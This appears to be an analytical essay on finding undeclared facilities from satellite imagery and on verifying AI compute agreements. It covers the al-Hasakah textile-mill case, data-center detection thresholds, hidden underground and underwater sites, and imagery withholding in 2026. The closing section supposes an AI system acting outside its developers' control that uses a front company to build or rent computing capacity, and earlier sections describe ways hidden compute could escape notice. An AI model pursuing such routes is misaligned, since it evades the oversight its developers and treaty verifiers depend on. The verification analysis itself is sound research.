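Investigators at the International Atomic Energy Agency had reasons to suspect Syria. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the east of the country that the agency later concluded was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. The investigators also believed that A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology to Libya, had another government as a customer. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the agency had letters between Khan and a Syrian official who had proposed visiting his laboratories.

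The location came from a Kuwaiti newspaper, which claimed in 2006 that relatives of President Bashar al-Assad were running a secret nuclear program at al-Hasakah. The newspaper attributed the information to Western European intelligence agencies. Carnegie Endowment's *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (2011) calls the story unconfirmed.

Investigators studying satellite images focused on the city's largest industrial complex, which closely resembled the plans for an enrichment plant that Khan had supplied to Libya. Both had three smaller buildings in the same arrangement around a large one, and both had a parking lot with a covered area to shade cars, according to the AP report as printed by Lincoln Daily News (2011). One investigator said he had seen no evidence that anybody had installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had asked to visit more than two years earlier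 but had not pressed the request.

In October 2011, Jeffrey Lewis heard that reporters were asking about the site. In *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded, he matched three ground photographs to the buildings in the satellite image. The photographs came from a Syrian textile company's website, which also had many pictures of spinning machines.

The photographs didn't settle the matter, because Syria could have built the complex for centrifuges and converted it after the Israeli bombing. The website's age seemed to support this, since the Internet Archive had first recorded it in November 2007, two months after the attack. Once people suspect a site, they can also start to treat missing evidence as incriminating. When a reader then pointed out that no high-voltage lines ran to the site, although either kind of plant would need them, Lewis wondered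 whether the cables were underground, which he thought would be a sign of concealment.

By the time Arms Control Wonk published *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011) a few days later, nobody in the discussion disputed that the place was now a textile factory. The remaining question was what its builders had intended. A student of Lewis's found Arabic articles saying that the company dated from 1976 and had imported machines from East Germany in 1983.

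Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, noticed manufacturers' logos on the machines in the company's photographs and began phoning the manufacturers. One manufacturer's representative remembered installing equipment there in 2003 and seeing workers throw out the old East German machines. Krüger then called a successor to the East German supplier and spoke to its chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, who said he had built "that thing."

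Grobe, the chief engineer from the spring of 1981 until the handover in April 1984, described the layout correctly before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles. The three smaller buildings were warehouses for finished yarn, raw cotton and raw polyester. They were different sizes because the mill used twice as much cotton as polyester.

Lewis checked this account against a Landsat image from May 1984. The image was very blurry, but the factory was big enough to show up in the right place. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was in January 1984. By then the factory had been under construction for nearly three years, so its builders can't have been following plans he was selling. Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) concludes that the place "is, and always has been, a textile mill".

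The evidence for that conclusion is very strong, because the engineer's memory, the company's history and the old satellite image are all consistent. But it doesn't explain the resemblance to Khan's plans. Lewis suggested that the Libyan plant might have been designed to look like a textile factory. Coincidence is at least as likely, because many factories have a main hall with a few warehouses beside it, covered parking is common in hot countries, and the investigators had looked at a lot of buildings before they found one that matched the plans.

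In November 2011, phone calls and an old image settled a suspicion that the IAEA had held for more than two years. Lewis argued that secrecy had protected the claim by keeping outsiders from checking it. He criticized the agency only mildly, though, because its call to a machine manufacturer could cause a diplomatic incident, while a reporter's would not.

### How small a data center can be before a search misses it

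Analysts can check a false alarm, but they may never learn that a search missed a site. They therefore have to estimate the miss rate by testing the search on sites they already know about.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier for data centers in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in a small sample but missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

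Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, so the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10. The classifier could start to fail at any size in that gap. A perfect score in a small sample also leaves room for misses. If a classifier finds 20 sites out of 20, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's classifier, so readers can't tell from their account how many sites it would flag across a whole country.

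They do explain why size should matter. Cooling equipment is the most distinctive feature that Epoch AI looks for, and smaller data centers use more ordinary kinds. The table gives their reasoning for three sizes. Its building figures are for the United States.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do |
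| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of commercial buildings have similar air conditioning |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters. A row of tall cooling towers would look odd next to a building that small, because towers of that size normally serve much larger buildings. The chillers for 1,000 H100-equivalents would look normal on a mid-sized commercial building. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12 m shipping container, and nothing about its exterior would distinguish it.

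Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. This is probably too confident, because Amazon's standard buildings can be well above that threshold and still lack the visible cooling equipment the argument depends on. The United States also has nearly six million commercial buildings, and the 3% of smaller ones that have a cooling tower add up to more than 150,000. Most of these towers are presumably much smaller than a data center's, but the software would have to tell them apart.

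Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centers for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many ordinary businesses, including supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, also draw 0.1 megawatts around the clock.

Searches that begin with documents miss small sites too. Epoch AI told 404 Media that it will overlook some data centers because no news story, rumor or database mentions them.

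All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can confidently rule out hidden data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They base this on general reasoning and list deliberate hiding among the questions that need more research. Chip accounting doesn't help much, because the upper limit it gives is at least ten times higher.

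They also warn that their 10,000 threshold relies on a single study, Clymer's. His result shows that someone using public data can detect sites of that size, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are undetectable. More effort might find them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has separately estimated how much computing capacity China could divert to a secret project. The group assumes that China starts a year before an AI agreement with the United States and that both countries carry out their plans competently. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the group's posts, quotes the group as 80% confident that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity before the United States had unambiguous evidence. That would be 40,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of around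 40 million. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

### Reused, underground and underwater sites

A search for new construction can miss a data center or factory in an existing building, just as it would have missed the Xinjiang camps in converted schools. Archive images are also less helpful here than they were at al-Hasakah, because they can show when a warehouse was built but may not show when its owner filled it with computers.

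A building converted into a large data center still needs power and cooling, so it will usually have new equipment on its roof or in its yard. Analysts can look for that equipment in sharp images from before and after the conversion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using thermal images as well. Because the chips run constantly and need constant cooling, a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day while neighboring buildings warm up and cool down. The paper does not test this idea, and a cold-storage warehouse might show a similar temperature pattern.

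An underground site is hidden from cameras once it is finished, but digging it produces rubble that satellites can detect. Suppose a hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents has a floor area of 2,000 square meters and a ceiling 6 m high. The builders would remove 12,000 cubic meters of rock, which would expand to about 18,000 cubic meters once broken. In a heap 3 m deep, the rubble would cover about 6,000 square meters, or 60 Sentinel-2 pixels. Tunnels would add to the heap, while a site in an existing mine would need less digging.

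The site also has to release its heat. If air carries away 10 megawatts and warms by 15 °C, the site has to blow out roughly 550 cubic meters of air per second. At 10 meters per second, that would need an opening more than 7 meters square. If the site uses water instead, it needs cooling equipment at the surface or a river or lake to absorb the heat. An image may show these features clearly but not their purpose, because mines and road tunnels need ventilation too.

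Governments already have ways to detect underground construction, including sensors that pick up ground vibrations. Because the sensors have to be near the site, Koopmanschap and Barten consider them suitable for checking a suspected location but not for searching a country.

Existing underwater data centers are small. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020 and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates the only commercial ones. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that a state would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 steel capsules to run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Each capsule would be more powerful than any that outsiders have verified in operation.

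Satellites would be unlikely to detect the finished site directly. Neither light nor radar penetrates far enough into seawater, and in most coastal waters the heat would disperse before noticeably warming the surface. In very calm water, the paper calculates a surface warming of about 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a thermal satellite might detect.

Underwater microphones could detect the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 km away. But wind farms, offshore platforms and ships' generators hum at the same frequencies, so a search by sound would also produce many false alarms. Confirming that the source was a data center would probably take a sonar survey of the seabed.

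Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and building the capsules takes similar skills and shipyards. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Analysts can follow these ships through their AIS signals and look for them in radar images if the signals stop.

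The site would probably need frequent repairs too. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. The operator could install a lot of spare equipment, but Teague and colleagues expect ships would still have to visit regularly, and satellites could photograph them.

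They conclude that a state trying to evade an AI agreement would be more likely to choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Both would be far easier to build and maintain than a seabed site, although inspectors might find them more easily once they were running.

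## How long a large new site stays unnoticed

When a company clears land for a large undeclared factory, the public learns what the site is only after the work becomes visible from above, a satellite takes a clear picture, someone looks at the picture, and someone correctly works out the factory's purpose. The detection delay consists of these four waits, which can overlap because a tip or a procurement notice may suggest a site's purpose before anyone has found it.

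### The four waits

Ground works on a new site usually become visible within days, because even free Sentinel-2 images show cleared ground. If the owner converts an existing building instead, nothing may show from above until workers install new cooling equipment, months into the project.

If a satellite passes every five days and cloud hides the site on 60% of passes, each pass has a 40% chance of producing a clear image. Getting one therefore takes 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 passes on average, or 12.5 days counted from just after a pass. Work that becomes visible at a random time waits 10 days on average, because the next pass is then an average of 2.5 days away instead of five.

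Under these assumptions, an analyst would nearly always have a clear image within a month, since the chance that six passes in a row fail is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Long waits are more common in practice because cloudy weeks tend to follow one another. If a monsoon hides the site on 95% of passes, the average wait rises to 100 days, and radar becomes the better tool.

If a team searches a region at a regular interval *T* and finds every visible site, a new site goes unnoticed for an average of *T*/2 after it becomes visible. If each search finds a fraction *p* of the visible sites, the average delay is *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2). With yearly searches, the average delay is nine months if each search finds 80% of visible sites and 18 months if each finds half.

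The formula underestimates how long a site stays unnoticed, because it doesn't lower the chance of detection for sites that have already been missed. Software that overlooks a building because of its unusual roof will probably overlook it again. Most of the world also has no regular public search for undeclared sites, so a site there stays unnoticed until somebody has a reason to look.

The time it takes to identify a site correctly varies the most. Decker Eveleth could recognize the domes at Yumen because he had seen the ones at Jilantai. A plain building with a flat roof may never be identified.

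### Where the time went in known cases

The delay in identifying the Belarusian missile base at Krichev-6 divides unusually clearly into two parts. About 130 of the roughly 140 days passed before President Lukashenko's announcement gave outside analysts a particular reason to search, and finding and identifying the site took them the other ten.

At Yumen, too, most of the delay occurred because nobody was looking. Planet's archive probably held usable images of the first work within days, and even a 12.5-day wait for a clear image would have been less than 3% of the total delay.

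Researchers could already see the construction at the reactor site near Leshan, in Sichuan, but had trouble identifying it. They needed procurement documents to correct their first guess about its purpose, since more pictures of the outside would have been little help.

| Site | Work began | First visible trace | First correct public identification | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen silo field | March 2020 | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | about 15 months |
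| Hami silo field | March 2021 | March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | under 5 months |
| Slowest Xinjiang camps | about mid-2017 | probably within weeks | August or September 2020 | up to about 3 years (estimate) |
| Ajman data center | by 3 May 2024 | 3 May 2024 | October 2024, by its developer | at least 5 months |
| Colossus data center, Memphis | around June 2024 (estimate) | summer 2024 (estimate) | 5 June 2024, by the chamber of commerce | about zero |

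The figure for the camps is based on the assumption that some camps begun in mid-2017 first became public in the large surveys of 2020. Analysts located others much sooner. The Ajman figure is based on the assumption that the construction yards in the May image belonged to the data center, not to a nearby housing development.

The start of work and the first visible trace have almost the same date because analysts usually date the start from the first image that shows a change. Surveying, land purchases and equipment orders come earlier. The two data center rows mainly show how long the projects went unannounced, so they are poor evidence of how quickly an analyst would find a site that was never announced.

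A more serious problem is that the table contains only sites that somebody found. If another project began in March 2020 and is still unknown, the table omits its delay, which is already more than six and a half years. An average of the known delays is therefore too low, and nobody can say by how much without knowing how many sites remain undiscovered. The launch pads that reporters described in 2026, right beside China's closely watched silo fields, show that this problem is real.

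### Is the site finished by then?

A delay of 15 months matters more for a project that takes a year than for one that takes four. Epoch AI tracks how quickly companies build data centers of around a gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's timelines from construction to operation range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. It lists Epoch AI's milestones as initial site work, the first sign of live electrical load, and one gigawatt of total power. Part of a site can be computing well before total power reaches a gigawatt.

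Other evidence supports the fast end of the range. Epoch AI (2025) said in its November newsletter that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less to build, and xAI expected to build Colossus 2 in 12 months. By late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 second in the world, with 946 megawatts of IT power.

The next table shows how much of the construction period would have passed before outsiders identified a site, assuming the same delays as in the known cases.

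| Detection delay | 12-month build | 24-month build | 3.6-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Hami) | 42% | 21% | 12% |
| 15 months (Yumen) | already finished | 63% | 35% |
| 3 years (slowest camps) | already finished | already finished | 83% |

With a delay like Yumen's, a government would have nine months to react to a site that takes two years to build before it was finished. A site that takes one year would be finished before the government noticed it. Some of Epoch AI's build times were company plans when it published them, and companies often miss their deadlines. These companies were also building openly, and a builder who had to avoid attention might work more slowly, which would give outsiders more time to react.

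### Chillers, workers and secrecy

Epoch AI argues that large AI data centers can be found mainly because the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. This is true of most finished sites, except Amazon's standard buildings. Chillers are less reliable as an early warning, because they can arrive as little as a month before the first computers are ready, as they did at DataOne's site in New Jersey.

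A large workforce also makes secrecy difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker has a one in a thousand chance of saying something that reaches a journalist. The chance of at least one leak is then 18% with 200 workers and 86% with 2,000. Drivers, caterers and landlords add to the number of people who know that something is going on.

That calculation treats every worker as equally informed and equally free to talk, and neither is realistic. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and the American public did not learn its purpose until August 1945. Most of the workers didn't know it either. (Wartime censorship helped, and Soviet spies found out anyway.)

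Leaks may also reveal a program without revealing its sites. The first reports of the Xinjiang camps came in the spring of 2017, but outsiders took until 2020 to locate most of those now on the public lists. A worker's account can greatly speed up identification if somebody has already found the building. Otherwise, it gives analysts a reason to search.

So Epoch AI's case is strong for a gigawatt campus in a country with a free press, and it weakens as sites get smaller.

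### The estimate that 98.5% of chips could be found

Governments with inspectors and access to company records could do much better than outside analysts. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for *Plan A*.

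The reasoning is that most chips are in giant data centers, which would be hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both governments would then move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side could audit.

The 98.5% figure depends on much cooperation that doesn't exist today. Both governments would have to order their chip companies to open their records and accept each other's auditors, and the United States would have to carry out its side competently. The figure is therefore an estimate of what a well-run agreement could achieve, and a poor guide to what a journalist with a Planet subscription would find.

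The 98.5% figure is also less certain than its decimal point suggests, and the group remains very uncertain about secret projects. Its 80% interval for what China could divert undetected is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's capacity, and finding 98.5% is close to the pessimistic end. If the remaining 20% probability is split evenly between the two ends, there is still about a 10% chance that China could divert more than 1.4%.

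Smuggling is a reason to doubt the customer records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China, which would be roughly a third of the country's total computing capacity and about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. That 3% is twice the share that *Plan A* predicts will go missing. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is about 1.4% of the world total.

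The estimate could still be right despite this, because many smuggled chips may be in large Chinese data centers that American inspectors could visit under an agreement. But smuggling means the original sellers' records would list the wrong owner for a significant share of the chips. Those chips would be an obvious choice if the Chinese government wanted to cheat.

If the world total is now around 40 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be about 600,000. That would fill around six 100-megawatt sites, and more as the world total grows. *Plan A* accepts the risk because it calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. That calculation is at least as speculative as the 98.5% figure.

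### When pictures are withheld

Everything said so far about clear images assumes that analysts can get them. In 2025 and 2026, that was not always true.

The first restriction came in early 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid. The United States briefly suspended the Ukrainian government's access to commercial images that the US government had bought. Maxar, now called Vantor, restored its service by 12 March, according to *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України* (Коваленко, 2025).

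The restrictions of 2026 also affected journalists and researchers. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran struck back at Israel and American bases in the Gulf. Planet normally releases its high-resolution images a few hours after taking them (Al-Monitor, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). On 6 March, it imposed a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Within a week, it had extended the hold to 14 days and added all of Iran.

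On 4 April, Planet told customers it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken since about 9 March. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do the same. Planet would still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing controls on who could order or buy images of conflict areas. It had never released images of American or allied bases, according to Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm hold back Gulf state images* (2026).

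The US government can order satellite companies to withhold images for national security, not just request it, under the federal license that every US commercial operator needs. *Blind Spots* (2026), in the magazine CJR, explains that the government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control. In 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. A request can work just as well when the US government is a company's biggest customer, as it is for these companies.

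Access came back slowly. Planet reopened its withheld archive in early July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In October, Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* described security zones where the American reseller could not deliver high-resolution images, including some places in Europe and North America, though the zones had shrunk considerably in the preceding weeks. Planet's access was still only partly restored in November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times opinion piece.

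A two-week hold only slightly hinders a search for a new factory. It lengthens the average wait for a clear image from 12.5 days to 26.5, which is still short compared with a delay of a year. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that the indefinite hold solved it any better. A four-month hold, by contrast, is a third of the time xAI expected to need for Colossus 2.

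When one company withholds its images, other sources are still available. Reporters switched to European, South American and Asian satellites, and the Copernicus program, which includes Sentinel-2, stayed open. Large construction would therefore still have shown up in free images, but an analyst who needed a sharp image to identify the building would have had to find another seller. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese companies quickly offered images of the places American firms had stopped covering, according to Militarnyi.

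The restrictions on Planet's imagery probably did the most harm by lengthening the time before anyone looked at a new site. Logan Williams of the investigative group Bellingcat told CJR that Planet's coverage and frequency helped his team find new stories. Analysts don't specially order images of an empty field just in case something is there. If Planet releases its archive later, they can still work out when construction began, but they will have missed months in which they might have noticed it.

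Further limits are possible. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

### Three hypothetical sites

The estimates in this table are rough judgments informed by the known cases. They assume that images are available and that the builder says nothing true about the site in public.

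| Wait | Remote site in a closely watched country | Factory in an industrial park with a believable cover story | 100 MW computing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible ground works | days | days | days, or months in an existing building |
| Clear image | one to two weeks | one to two weeks | one to two weeks |
| Someone to look | 1 to 12 months | almost none | 1 to 12 months |
| Correct identification | weeks to several months | years, perhaps never | often not before the cooling equipment appears |
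| Likely total | 3 to 18 months | at least 2 years, with no upper limit | 9 to 24 months |

The remote site might be a large military plant in the desert of western China. It would have few neighbors, but its isolation would make it stand out in satellite images. The plant would need worker housing, a road and a power line. The road and power line may run for many kilometers from the nearest town, and an analyst can follow either one to the site. Some people also search China's deserts for a living, so the estimate is close to the delays for Yumen, Hami and Krichev-6.

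That estimate assumes that analysts recognize the plant's design. If the design is unfamiliar, they may find the plant in a few months but argue for years about what it is. The estimate also depends on the country, because the same plant could go unnoticed far longer in a desert that no research group studies.

People discover the factory in an industrial park almost immediately, but the discovery is nearly worthless. The local newspaper may print a picture of the mayor at the groundbreaking. If the builder says the factory will make pumps but it will actually make missile parts, thousands of people will know where it is and almost all of them will be wrong about what it is. The detection delay, as defined, continues even though the location is known.

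The textile mill at al-Hasakah shows how little investigators can tell about a factory from the outside. They suspected the mill although it was harmless, and it would be at least as easy to mistake a harmful factory for a harmless one, especially when nobody has a reason to be suspicious.

An analyst who becomes suspicious can test the cover story. A pump factory shouldn't need a substation large enough for a small city, and it should have trucks taking pumps away. Customs records might show the wrong kind of machine tools. A builder who picks a cover story close to the truth will pass most of these tests, because a factory that makes precision parts for civilian aircraft needs much the same buildings, machines and staff as one that makes them for missiles. The truth will then probably come from an employee, an accident or a captured product. Two years is a guess at the minimum time before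 such a factory is identified, and some may never be.

The computing site has 100 megawatts of IT power. Judging by the largest sites in Epoch AI's database, that would run 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents. With overheads, the facility would draw 120 to 140 megawatts at peak. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the owner would spend about $3.5 billion to $4 billion.

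A site this large is difficult to disguise once it is complete. If it used cooling towers like the 30-megawatt ones at Google's Omaha data center, it would need around four, and each fan would be 11 pixels wide in a 50 cm image. But the towers arrive perhaps 9 to 18 months after ground clearing, and until then the building could be mistaken for a warehouse. By the time somebody has noticed the towers and bought a sharp image, the first computers may be running.

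The estimate depends heavily on location. In the United States, an air quality permit for the generators could reveal the project before the walls are up. In China, where outsiders can see fewer permits, an estimate of two years may be too short. The owner could also put the computers inside a working steelworks, which already has heavy power lines and gives off a lot of heat. Analysts would then see no ground clearing and would be unlikely to recognize the change.

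### A client nobody has met

The owner of a computing site may not need to hide the building. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, or an AI system acting outside its developers' control could set up a company, hire a lawyer and a project manager, and order an ordinary data center from ordinary contractors. The company would announce that it will rent out computing power.

Analysts would find this site as quickly as any other data center of its size, and they would correctly identify it as one. The announcement might even come before the ground is cleared, as it did for many of the sites Epoch AI tracks. But analysts would still not know whom the site serves, which is also true of many declared sites.

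A large workforce does not make it hard to hide the client's identity. Even if all 2,000 workers in the earlier calculation talked freely to journalists, they would say only that they were building a data center. Keeping the client secret involves far fewer people than keeping the building secret. It is also normal in the industry, where rental agreements are often private.

The money is harder to explain. A company with no history that wants to spend $4 billion will have to deal with banks, insurers, a utility and chip suppliers, and most will ask who is behind it and how it will pay. An AI client would need people to sign contracts and answer those questions, although they might not know whom they were really working for. But some of these checks are weak. The alleged Supermicro scheme moved $2.5 billion of servers through a front company before prosecutors brought charges.

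These checks produce private records, so an outside analyst would normally learn of a problem only through a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation. Any estimate of the delay is unreliable without a known case to base it on. A hidden client that needed fewer computers could rent them in an existing data center, leaving no new site for a satellite to find.
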